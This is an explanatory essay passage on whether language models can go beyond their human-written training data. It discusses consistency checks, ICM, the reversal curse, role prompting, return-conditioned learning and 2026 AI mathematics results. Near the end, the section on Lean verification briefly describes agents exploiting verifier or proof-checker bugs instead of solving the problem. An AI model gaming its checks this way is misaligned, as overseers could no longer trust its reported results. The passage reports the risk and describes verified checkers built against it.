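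With up to four repetitions, GPT-4o-mini's forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

The betting calculation helps to explain why. Suppose a forecast's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Changing 50 and 70 per cent to 40 and 60 raises the combined score of the two forecasts by about 0.04, whether or not the event happens. That gain is tiny, and it applies only to the two forecasts combined. If the event happens, 40 per cent was a worse forecast than the original 50.

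Among the models Paleka and colleagues tested, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation exceeded 0.9 on the check for conditional probabilities, for questions from forecasting websites. But stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation gives little reason to expect that making a given model more consistent will make it more accurate.

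### Errors that most authors share

When a model reviews its own answer to a question about a popular misconception, it relies on the same training text from which it learned the misconception. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic tends to miss the same errors as the model it criticises, and that a separately trained critic can do better. More rounds of self-review are therefore unlikely to correct an error that appears throughout the model's training data.

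Most misconceptions aren't that pervasive, because somebody has usually written a correction. The model may have learned the difference between what is true and what people tend to believe, even if its immediate answers don't reflect it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which is meant to bring out this knowledge without human labels. ICM labels a set of claims as true or false by looking for labels that support one another.

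Let *xᵢ* be a claim and *yᵢ* its label. The score of a set of labels is

*U* = α × Σᵢ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled claims) − number of logical conflicts

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all express one idea. On its own, this term would reward giving every claim the same label. The second term prevents that by counting broken rules, such as the rule that two solutions to a mathematics problem can't both be right if their final answers differ. The constant α sets how much each term matters.

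Finding the best possible labels for thousands of claims would take far too much computation, so the algorithm builds up a good set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model considers most probable, given the labels so far.
3. If this breaks a logical rule, it tries every consistent way to label the two claims involved and picks the one with the highest score.
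4. If the score has risen, it keeps the change. If the score has fallen by an amount *d*, it keeps the change with probability *e*^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* gets smaller as the search goes on.

The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4 and can return to claims it has already labelled. Sometimes accepting a lower score helps it escape from bad early labels. It accepts a 1-point fall 37 per cent of the time when *T* is 1, but less than 2 per cent of the time when *T* is 0.25. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

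Wen and colleagues compared fine-tuning on ICM's labels with fine-tuning on other labels. On school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ICM's labels worked as well as the correct answers. On a test of which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless, they worked better than labels from human workers. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The reward model scored 75.0 per cent on a standard benchmark, against 72.2 for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. Another reward model preferred the resulting assistant to its human-supervised counterpart in 60 per cent of comparisons.

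ICM beat people by the widest margin at telling which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time. ICM reached 80 per cent, the same as training on the true answers. This is superhuman in the weak sense, and it shows that a pre-trained model can be better than ordinary annotators at a task, in a way that training on human labels would not bring out.

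The other comparisons with human labels show less. In the chatbot test, each training label came from one person, while the answer key was a majority vote of four, so ICM may have done better mainly by avoiding individual people's random mistakes. The TruthfulQA result is more relevant to shared errors, because the popular answer to its questions is often wrong. But the test has an answer key only because informed people had already corrected these misconceptions, and the model's training data probably included some of the corrections. ICM can apparently choose informed writers' answers over popular ones, but this doesn't show that it could detect an error that nobody has corrected.

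### Why consistency is not truth

Beliefs can be consistent with one another and still all be wrong. In the blog experiment, the human annotators' labels never contradicted one another but were right only 60 per cent of the time. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster answering 50 per cent to every question passes several of their consistency checks, even though its answers give no information about what will happen.

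Logical rules can exclude some sets of beliefs, but they usually leave many others. Suppose a model has correctly ranked 100 essays from best to worst. Reversing the ranking would make every comparison wrong, but it would not create a contradiction in which A beats B and B also beats A. Both rankings would satisfy the rule that ICM uses for comparisons, so the algorithm has to rely on the model's existing judgement of quality to favour the right one.

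Wen and colleagues demonstrated this dependence with a task designed to make ICM fail. They defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, then had ICM judge which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing. The model judged poems by a different standard, and making its labels coherent could not reveal the researchers' preference.

Checking beliefs for consistency can help expose a single false belief among true ones, but not a group of false beliefs that support each other. If historians have dated a king's reign wrongly and derived the dates of his wars, buildings and successors from it, all these dates will agree with each other. A model that changed an accurate date to match them would become more consistent but less accurate.

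### Facts stored but not connected

A model can also learn to make accurate predictions without learning what connects them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on simulated planetary orbits from ten million solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and used a program to look for the formula that best described its predictions.

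The true force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. The model's predictions implied a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19*m*₁, which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model, which received the masses, positions and velocities directly, recovered the correct law each time.

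This result bears on Cunningham's argument that reasoning goes furthest where a few quantities determine many facts. Planetary motion is the standard example, but this model learned to predict it without learning the law it would have needed to work out anything else. The model was small and trained only on coordinates, whereas a language model has also read Newton's law in words and can write it down and apply it.

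A simpler case is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model that has learned "Alice's husband is Bob" may be unable to say who Bob's wife is. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that a fair test has to use the proper inverse of the relation, since "dogs are mammals" does not imply "mammals are dogs". In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traced the problem to the order of words in the training text and ruled out a failure to understand inverse relations.

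In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested whether a model can make the missing connections by reasoning. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, then used reinforcement learning to train one version to reason about these facts before answering and another to answer directly.

Reasoning helped greatly when the model had to combine two facts, such as concluding that dogs are warm-blooded after learning that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded. On such questions, the reasoning version did about as well as a model that had all the facts in its prompt. The reasoning version could recall one fact at a time, as in the two-fact experiment by Abreu and colleagues.

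Pure reversals remained hard. The researchers taught the model descriptions of fictional celebrities, then gave it a description and asked for the name. A model that answered directly failed even with 16 attempts, so a majority vote would have had no correct answers to count. The reasoning version got some right by trial and error. When asked to name the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, it recalled one celebrity after another and what each was known for, rejecting an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist and many others.

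This method uses facts only in the direction in which the model learned them, so the model doesn't have to reverse them. It works if the model produces the right name and correctly recalls that person's description, but often one of these steps fails. It also gets slower as the number of candidates grows. The experiment had only 120 names, and the researchers had specifically trained the model to produce them at random. A model could not go through everyone mentioned in its pre-training data this way.

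Developers can instead make the connections during training. In deductive closure training, which Akyürek and colleagues proposed in 2024, a model writes out statements that follow from a set of documents, judges which of them are likely to be true together, and learns from those. Chaudhry and colleagues class this among methods that add targeted examples to the training data, and object that such methods require developers to know which connections will matter and scale poorly to large data sets. In their experiment, one such method gave no measurable benefit on a second set of facts to which they had not applied it, whereas the benefit of reasoning carried over. Training a model on its own inferences can also spread any error in the premises.

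Other changes to training have reduced the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversal tasks from near zero to 50 per cent by changing its fine-tuning data. But a model that answers better may still not have connected the facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that models whose training objective had largely fixed the problem stored "A is B" and "B is A" as two separate entries.

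### Facts never recorded

Future stock prices are an extreme case of facts that nobody has recorded. News and past prices may contain clues, but traders have already acted on many of them.

*The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested whether more reasoning improves stock predictions. Models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google ranked the same 100 American stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks, bet against the ten lowest, and held each position for five days. The models received numerical data, news articles, or the same articles without names and dates, which made it harder for the models to recall what had happened. Within each comparison, only the reasoning setting changed.

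The experiment compared low reasoning with the least reasoning each model allowed, using three models and three kinds of input. After trading costs, low reasoning did better in six of the nine comparisons and worse in three, but all nine results were compatible with no effect. The largest estimated gain was 0.062 percentage points a day, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.072 to a gain of 0.196.

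Chen and Wang repeated the predictions for 48 of the days, giving three runs in all. In this smaller test, low reasoning reduced the DeepSeek model's returns by 9.0 basis points a day on the articles without names, a statistically significant loss. The highest reasoning setting did not reliably beat no reasoning. The loss is less striking because it came from one of nine similar comparisons. If these were independent and reasoning had no effect, at least one result this extreme would occur about 12 per cent of the time.

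The study found no sign that reasoning helps, but it could easily have missed a useful gain. Chen and Wang considered anything above 0.25 basis points a day worthwhile, which is about 0.6 per cent a year. Even their most sensitive comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain only if it was at least 6.2 basis points a day, or roughly 15 per cent a year. OpenAI's model also reasoned very little. The reported totals imply that it used only about 90 reasoning tokens per task at the low setting, while DeepSeek's used about 22,000 on average across its three reasoning settings.

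*Quant-Arena* (2026) found a similar lack of progress when models had to design whole trading strategies. For six of nine models, the highest reasoning setting did not give the best score. Only one of the 38 combinations of model and setting beat the market, and it used medium effort.

Training on the task has worked better. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports that existing models were too optimistic, predicting gains in 69 to 76 per cent of cases when prices rose in only 51 per cent. After reinforcement learning on stock forecasts, a model with 30 billion parameters outperformed every frontier model in the comparison. Historical prices make such training easy, but in much of science and engineering each result requires a slow or expensive experiment. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that the time and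 expense are the main obstacle to superhuman performance in those fields.

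## Experiments on asking a model for superhuman answers

Asking a model to answer as a genius would takes almost no extra compute. In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that a model trained to predict human text might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed. He said that if the network is smart enough, you can ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person might not exist, but he thought there was a good chance that the network could work out how they would behave.

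When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said the data of regular people. He argued that predicting their words well requires understanding the thoughts, feelings and ideas that produced them, and that a model with that understanding could predict a person with a combination of traits that nobody has. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He had given the same premise in a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), where he described learning to predict the next word as learning a world model.

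### Extending a pattern beyond the best author

An invented example shows how the argument could work. Surveyors measure a hill whose true height is 1,000 metres. Careless surveyors report 1,030 metres on average, ordinary ones 1,020 and careful ones 1,010. A model that has learned how the reported height falls as surveyors take more care could extend the pattern by one step and answer 1,000 metres, a height nobody reported.

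If all the surveyors also relied on a marker placed 5 metres too high, they would report 1,035, 1,025 and 1,015, and the same reasoning would give 1,005. Extending the pattern removes the error that shrinks with care, but not the error that all the surveyors share. The request also has to specify how far to extend the pattern, which asking for a "superhuman" answer does not do. Without the marker error, taking two steps instead of one would give 990 instead of the correct 1,000.

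*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, argues that predicting case histories well may take a better theory than their authors had. For example, a doctor who records symptoms and outcomes accurately but explains them wrongly still gives a model the data for a better explanation.

The usual objection to Sutskever's argument is that the training data contains depictions of people wiser than every human author, but no text written by one. Ordinary people wrote the lines of the oracles, geniuses and superintelligent computers in these texts. The most likely continuation of "the superintelligence replied" is therefore what a novelist would have written, and more training brings the model's answer closer to the novelist's. Sutskever's argument works only if the model predicts what the character would say if the description were true,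 and pre-training rewards that only where the author managed to write it.

The objection is weaker for combinations of traits. Cunningham points out that language models can write a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode, which arguably no person could do without help. The data contain both the style and the episode, so the model only has to combine them. But Sutskever's person of far greater mental ability must have at least one trait that exceeds anything in the data.

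Sutskever's later remarks give some reason to doubt that models can do this. In November 2025, he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a coding model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He also compared models to a student who practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will probably have a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for 100. He suggested that models may make mistakes where the pre-training data happens to give less support, though he called "support" a loose term.

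He did not withdraw the 2023 argument, and these were his impressions of the models of the time, not measurements. But if models are unreliable where they have little training data, they would find it hard to imitate a person wiser than anyone who has ever written.

### How a prompt selects among authors

A pre-trained model predicts what would come after the prompt, so changing the prompt changes which kinds of text the model draws on. This is called conditioning. Cunningham quotes a blogger who says that a more intelligent question gets a more intelligent answer from ChatGPT, just as a more Spanish question gets a more Spanish one.

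Suppose three kinds of author wrote equal shares of the training data on some subject, where every question has two possible answers. The authors are right 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time. With no clue about the author, a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 is right 70 per cent of the time. If the prompt contains a clue, Bayes' rule gives the new weight of each kind of author:

P(author | prompt) = P(author) × P(prompt | author) / P(prompt)

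Suppose the prompt is a phrase that appears in 1 per cent of the weakest authors' texts, 3 per cent of the middle group's and 16 per cent of the best authors'. The weights become 5, 15 and 80 per cent, and accuracy rises to

0.05 × 50% + 0.15 × 70% + 0.80 × 90% = 85%

A perfect prompt would put all the weight on the best authors and reach 90 per cent. No choice of weights can do better, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged.

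A badly chosen prompt can also lower accuracy, because the effect of a phrase depends on who tends to use it, which may have little to do with what it means. Leading experts seldom call themselves geniuses, while cranks sometimes do. If claiming to be a genius were 16 times as common among the weakest authors as among the best, with the middle group unchanged, accuracy would fall to 55 per cent.

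To pass 90 per cent, the system needs something besides a better choice of author:

| What the system does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gives one answer, with no clue about the author | 70% |
| Gives one answer after the useful prompt | 85% |
| Gives one answer after a perfect prompt | 90% |
| Takes a majority vote of three answers after a perfect prompt | 97% |
| Draws one answer from each kind of author and uses a perfect verifier | 98.5% |

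The vote has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, and it helps only if the best authors' mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. If those authors always get the same tenth of the questions wrong, three answers are no better than one. The verifier can still help with those questions, because it can pick out a right answer from a weaker author. The figure of 98.5 per cent assumes that the three kinds of author make mistakes independently, so all three are wrong only 1.5 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1).

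A model could also pass 90 per cent by reasoning its way to answers that none of the authors gave. It could also do so by extrapolating, as in the surveying example, if it had learned what makes some authors more accurate and not just which answers each kind of author tends to give.

Most people use models that have had further training, which makes this more complicated. Developers fine-tune chatbots on answers written by paid workers, and Cunningham notes that this moves a model towards imitating those workers, who usually aren't experts. A prompt that names an expert may then partly undo that effect. Reinforcement learning adds another complication, because the model no longer predicts any author's text.

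### Asking a question or continuing a record

Rewording a prompt can also draw on a different kind of knowledge. In Cunningham's example, the prompt can be a question about where Venus will be or the start of a record of where it was observed. In human text, the answer to the question comes from somebody's theory of the planets, while the rest of the record depends on where Venus was. If astronomers all use a slightly wrong theory, the best prediction includes their error after the question but not after the start of the record.

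The same difference could arise with a pattern that no scientist has noticed. A model asked whether a set of observations contains a pattern should answer, as a scientist would, that none is known, but it may still follow the pattern when asked to predict further observations. Cunningham suggests that researchers could collect such predictions systematically, which might make the pattern easier for people to identify.

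Asking a model to continue a record is a more promising way to get a superhuman answer than describing a superhuman author, because records contain information that their authors did not understand. In the surveying example, it would mean asking for an accurate instrument's reading instead of a wiser surveyor's opinion. But it works only if the model has found the pattern in the records. The planetary model that Vafa and colleagues trained predicted orbits almost perfectly, so continuing a record would have worked well, even though the model had not learned the law of gravity. On many other subjects, people wrote down many opinions but few raw observations.

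The closest precedent Cunningham gives is the finding, reported since the 1950s, that linear regression models predict better than experts in clinical judgements based on a few cues. Those models learned from recorded outcomes, whereas a language model would have to find the outcomes among the explanations people gave for them.

### Asking for a score above any in the data

Return-conditioned supervised learning, a method from reinforcement learning, is a precise way to ask a model for better performance than usual. Researchers train a network on recorded attempts at a task to predict each action from the current situation and the attempt's return, which is the total reward for the whole attempt. They then enter a high return, and the network chooses actions that tend to go with it.

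Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what this method can achieve. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the chance of choosing an action is

P(action | situation) × P(return | situation, action) / P(return | situation)

The first factor is how often the recorded players took the action. The rest of the formula adjusts that frequency according to how often the action led to the requested return. An action that nobody took has a probability of zero, whatever return the user requests. If no attempt earned the requested return, the formula divides zero by zero, so the data do not determine what the network will do. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same rule for tasks with several kinds of reward.

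Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the result can fall short of the request. Let α be the smallest share of attempts that earn the requested return from any starting position, ε the largest chance that a step turns out differently from what usually happens, and *H* the number of steps. If the request is reduced after each step by the reward already earned, the average shortfall is at most

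ε × (1/α + 2) × *H*²

The guarantee gets weaker as the requested return gets rarer, and there is none for a return that never occurs.

Another problem is that a high return can be due to luck. In one of their examples, the recorded players choose between two actions. The good action succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but the players choose it only 10 per cent of the time. The bad action succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and the players choose it the other 90 per cent of the time. Each action therefore accounts for half of the successes, so a network asked for success picks the good action half the time. It succeeds in 50 per cent of its attempts, compared with 18 per cent for the players and the 90 per cent it would reach by always choosing the good action. A request for the advice of a successful investor could have the same flaw, since some successful investors were lucky.

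Even when chance plays no part in a task, very good attempts may be too rare to learn from. In another example, the best action after one opening move earns 1 point per step, but the recorded players find it only a tenth of the time, while the best action after the other opening earns half a point and the players find it half the time. The second opening can therefore earn at most half the maximum return. Most attempts that scored some points but less than half the maximum began with this worse opening, so requesting a return in that range makes the network more likely to choose it. Only a request for more than half the maximum favours the better opening, but attempts that good are so rare that learning from them takes about 10^(*H*/2) recorded attempts, where *H* is the number of steps, or ten billion for a 20-step task.

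The method also cannot, in general, join the good half of one attempt to the good half of another. Suppose some travellers took a fast route from A to B and a slow one from B to C, while others did the opposite. No record contains a journey that is fast on both halves. Dynamic programming, which works out the best way to continue from each point, can combine the two fast halves. Asking the network for a fast journey may not, because its training data included no such journey. With a chain of thought, the network could in principle do the same as dynamic programming by reasoning about each half separately.

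These results apply to a perfect network with unlimited data, or to one whose errors are small on returns like those in its training data. A real network has to generalise, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that a sufficiently simple and structured one can use low-return attempts to learn about high-return ones. Sutskever's argument depends on this kind of generalisation, and there is some evidence for it. Chen, Lu and colleagues, who introduced the Decision Transformer, a well-known network of this kind, in 2021, reported some extrapolation when they requested higher returns than any in the data on certain tasks, such as the Atari game Seaquest. Brandfonbrener and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their theory and experiments that the method is unlikely to be a general solution, though it shows promise when outcomes are predictable and the recorded behaviour is good.

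### Buggy code, strong players and expert roles

The effect of conditioning is clearest when the prompt makes a model perform below its ability. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, on prompts containing either correct code or subtly buggy code. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code, and the gap grew with model size. A larger model predicts more accurately what kind of program it is continuing, including how good the programmer is.

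Removing the bugs from the prompt therefore improves the answer, but only up to what the model could already do. In the three-author example, removing them moves weight away from the weakest authors. The instruction failed, which also shows that a request for quality can affect the answer less than other evidence about the author.

Karvonen (2024) found a similar result in chess. A network trained on the text of chess games had learned to estimate the players' skill from their moves, and strengthening its internal signal for high skill raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times. The largest gain came in games that began with random moves, which had made the network play much worse. Restoring its normal level of play in such games does not take it beyond the players it learned from. A rating written at the top of a game record should work like the internal signal, and a researcher could request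 a rating higher than any in the data.

With general language models, researchers have mostly tested role prompts, such as telling the model that it is an expert in the subject. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that role prompts improved reasoning or knowledge of a field, but Zheng and colleagues found that they did not reliably improve answers to factual questions. Studies that gave models a demographic identity found that the results depended heavily on the prompt's wording and the evaluation method.

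*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that the effect depends on the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, every version of the expert role lowered accuracy, and the shortest version did the least damage. On MT-Bench, where a language model scores open-ended answers out of 10, a long description of an expert helped in five of eight categories:

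| MT-Bench category | Change in score with an expert role |
|---|---|
| Extracting information from a text | +0.65 |
| Science and engineering | +0.60 |
| Mathematics | −0.10 |
| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

The other three categories that improved were writing, role play and reasoning. The paper's explanation is that models acquire facts and basic reasoning in pre-training, and that extra instructions can interfere with using them. Roles help more when the answer must follow a particular form or manner.

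The MT-Bench results are less certain than the MMLU result, because the benchmark has only ten questions per category and a judge may give higher marks to an answer that only sounds more expert. The effect also varied with the model and with where in the prompt the role appeared. Still, if naming an expert brought out knowledge that a model normally fails to use, accuracy on multiple-choice questions should have risen, but it fell. One possible reason is that the developers had already trained the model to give the best answer it could, so naming an expert could add little.

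Developers can train a model to give good answers even after a poor prompt. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, split documents into chunks and had a stronger, fully trained model rewrite the next chunk whenever the original was poor or unsafe. The stronger model also judged the original, the rewrite and attempts by the model being trained, which then learned from the versions judged best. The earlier part of the document stayed unchanged, so the new model learned to continue bad text with good text, which Codex failed to do.

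Tan and colleagues dropped the assumption that a good continuation is a likely one, and used a stronger model's judgements to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters. This improved factual accuracy by 36.2 per cent and safety by 18.5 per cent relative to standard pre-training. The gain came from the stronger model's judgements, so it is not evidence that the small model could have found the better answers if asked for them.

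### Naming a role and adding reasoning

Asking a model to "think step by step" works differently from giving it a role, because it makes the model write out its working before it answers. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that adding "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent. Sutskever likewise said in his 2023 interview with Patel that models were bad at reasoning in several steps when they had to do it mentally, but quite good when they could think out loud.

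So adding the phrase also changes how much compute the model uses. Suppose a question has 100 tokens and the answer has 5. A 20-token role description increases the number of tokens processed by about a fifth. A 300-token chain of thought nearly quadruples it and, by the theorems on chains of thought, may also let the model solve problems that it could not solve directly. The phrase makes less difference to current reasoning models, which write a chain of thought without being asked.

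An expert role may lead a model to write a longer answer, so if a prompt such as "answer as a superhuman mathematician would" raises a score, the experimenter has to check whether the model also used more tokens. A fair test would compare four conditions, with and without the role and with and without reasoning, and keep the reasoning the same length in the two conditions that include it.

On present evidence, a prompt that only names a superhuman author selects among the answers a model could already give, and does not correct their inconsistencies. It can, however, reduce contradictions between authors. If a model answers one question as a modern doctor would and the next as a nineteenth-century doctor would, specifying one author removes that contradiction, but the model still reproduces any contradictions in that author's own beliefs. The prompt can also reduce mistakes that better authors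 make less often, but it cannot correct errors that the best authors share or connect facts that the model has stored separately. Those improvements have to come from the reasoning that follows the prompt or from an outside check.

This could still be wrong if models can extrapolate, which has not been tested directly. A researcher could train a model on texts by simulated authors, each labelled with the author's accuracy, up to a maximum of 90 per cent. All the authors would share a few false beliefs, and the questions would be logically linked so that contradictions could be counted. The researcher would then ask for answers from an author who is right 99 per cent of the time and compare them with answers under the 90 per cent label, using the same temperature and no chain of thought. If accuracy rose above that of the best authors, the model would have extrapolated. If the shared false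 beliefs also disappeared, asking for a more accurate author would have corrected errors that every author in the data made.

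## Results that go beyond what people had found

Unlike a benchmark question, an open problem has no known answer. A system that solves one after many capable people have tried and failed reaches Cunningham's super-strong grade for that problem. AI systems did this many times in 2026, mostly in mathematics.

A new best solution is more impressive if people had tried hard to find one. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to raise their score. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of the problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. But Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said that an expert might have obtained any one of the 23 improvements with a few months of work.

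The unit distance problem had received far more attention. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Paul Erdős conjectured an answer in 1946. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model used ideas from a distant field to find a counterexample, which Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Within weeks of seeing this approach, which everyone had missed for 80 years, human mathematicians substantially improved on the result.

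### A better bound on the zeros of the zeta function

The best public record of how a model reached a new result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function takes complex numbers as input, and the zeros that matter for the primes (inputs where the function equals zero) all have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that their real part is always exactly ½, which puts them all on one vertical line. Without a proof of the hypothesis, mathematicians tried to prove that at least some proportion of these zeros lie on the line, and over the decades they raised the proven proportion to 41.6 per cent. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised it to 67.2 per cent.

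Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model working on parts of the task. They wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. This was not an extraordinary budget, since AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its longest hacking tests, but Anthropic's figure leaves out the text the model read.

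The result combines work by several mathematicians. In 1973, Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros, but these required assuming the Riemann hypothesis. More recent papers by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh removed that assumption, and the model combined them with a paper that Bombieri published in 2000. The model built a quadratic form, an expression such as 3*x*² − 2*y*², in which zeros on the line contribute a positive part and zeros off the line a negative part. It then applied an inequality that uses two overall sums to limit the form's rank, roughly the number of independent terms.

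An elementary inequality of the same type shows how two sums can reveal a count. If a list of numbers has a positive sum *S*, and their squares add up to *Q*, then

number of positive entries ≥ *S*² / *Q*

A list with *S* = 60 and *Q* = 90 must contain at least 40 positive numbers, however many negative ones there are. Mathematicians can sometimes calculate both sums without knowing any of the entries, and for the zeta function they can do this using the primes.

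The model reasoned its way to a new conclusion from human-written papers that nobody had combined in this way, which is close to what Cunningham calls interpolation. The first 650 ideas failed and a longer, more thorough attempt succeeded. This suggests that depth mattered more than the number of attempts, but there was only one run of each kind, and the second could build on the first.

The subagents checked the result by searching for counterexamples, proving it again from scratch and downloading 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the proof, and two outside experts examined it. The model and another employee also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

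Sumner chose the target and otherwise mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks this helped, because the model had at first judged progress unlikely. Gómez-Serrano also found that encouragement seemed to improve AlphaEvolve's results, but could not explain why. In the zeta run, the messages may have helped at least partly by keeping the model working, so that it used more inference compute.

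In an annotated transcript of one subagent, Anthropic notes that the export leaves out the model's private reasoning. Readers can see the commands, files and messages, but not everything that led to the decisive idea. Claude wrote the commentary afterwards.

The bound reaches the super-strong grade for this problem because specialists had worked on it for decades. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* pointed out that the bound brought the Riemann hypothesis itself no closer to a solution, and Anthropic did not expect the model's techniques to lead to one.

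### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Alpöge contributed much more than Sumner had. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him.

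His main example is an argument by Stepanov that settles the analogue of the hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. The argument relies on multiplicity, meaning that an expression can equal zero several times over at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for one in a chain of theta lifts, a construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* steps, with each step standing in for multiplicity.

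The work also built on other AI results. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI released a related determinant argument, to 16 November. By mid-October, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that all the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edges of the strip where they can occur. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through that proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Six weeks of collaboration between an expert and a model are hard to convert into a number of tokens, so the inference compute used is not comparable with that of the August run.

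The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to check by reading. The statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), sets out four conditions for trusting it:

1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
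3. The theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed this.
4. Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results for all 175,187 files of the proof. Two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof by the evening of the day Alpöge released it.

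These precautions matter because a search against a verifier can find the verifier's errors instead of a solution, as DeepSeek found with reward models. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, although Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked. He wrote con-leche, one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

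People had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so the collaboration reaches the super-strong grade for this problem. The case is weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone, because Alpöge chose the direction and recognised which ideas belonged together.

### Proofs from a single prompt

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 involved much less guidance. Aaronson (2026) counts 372 major results in the release in *The Mathocalypse*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the compute for an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, a setting the company sells to the public.

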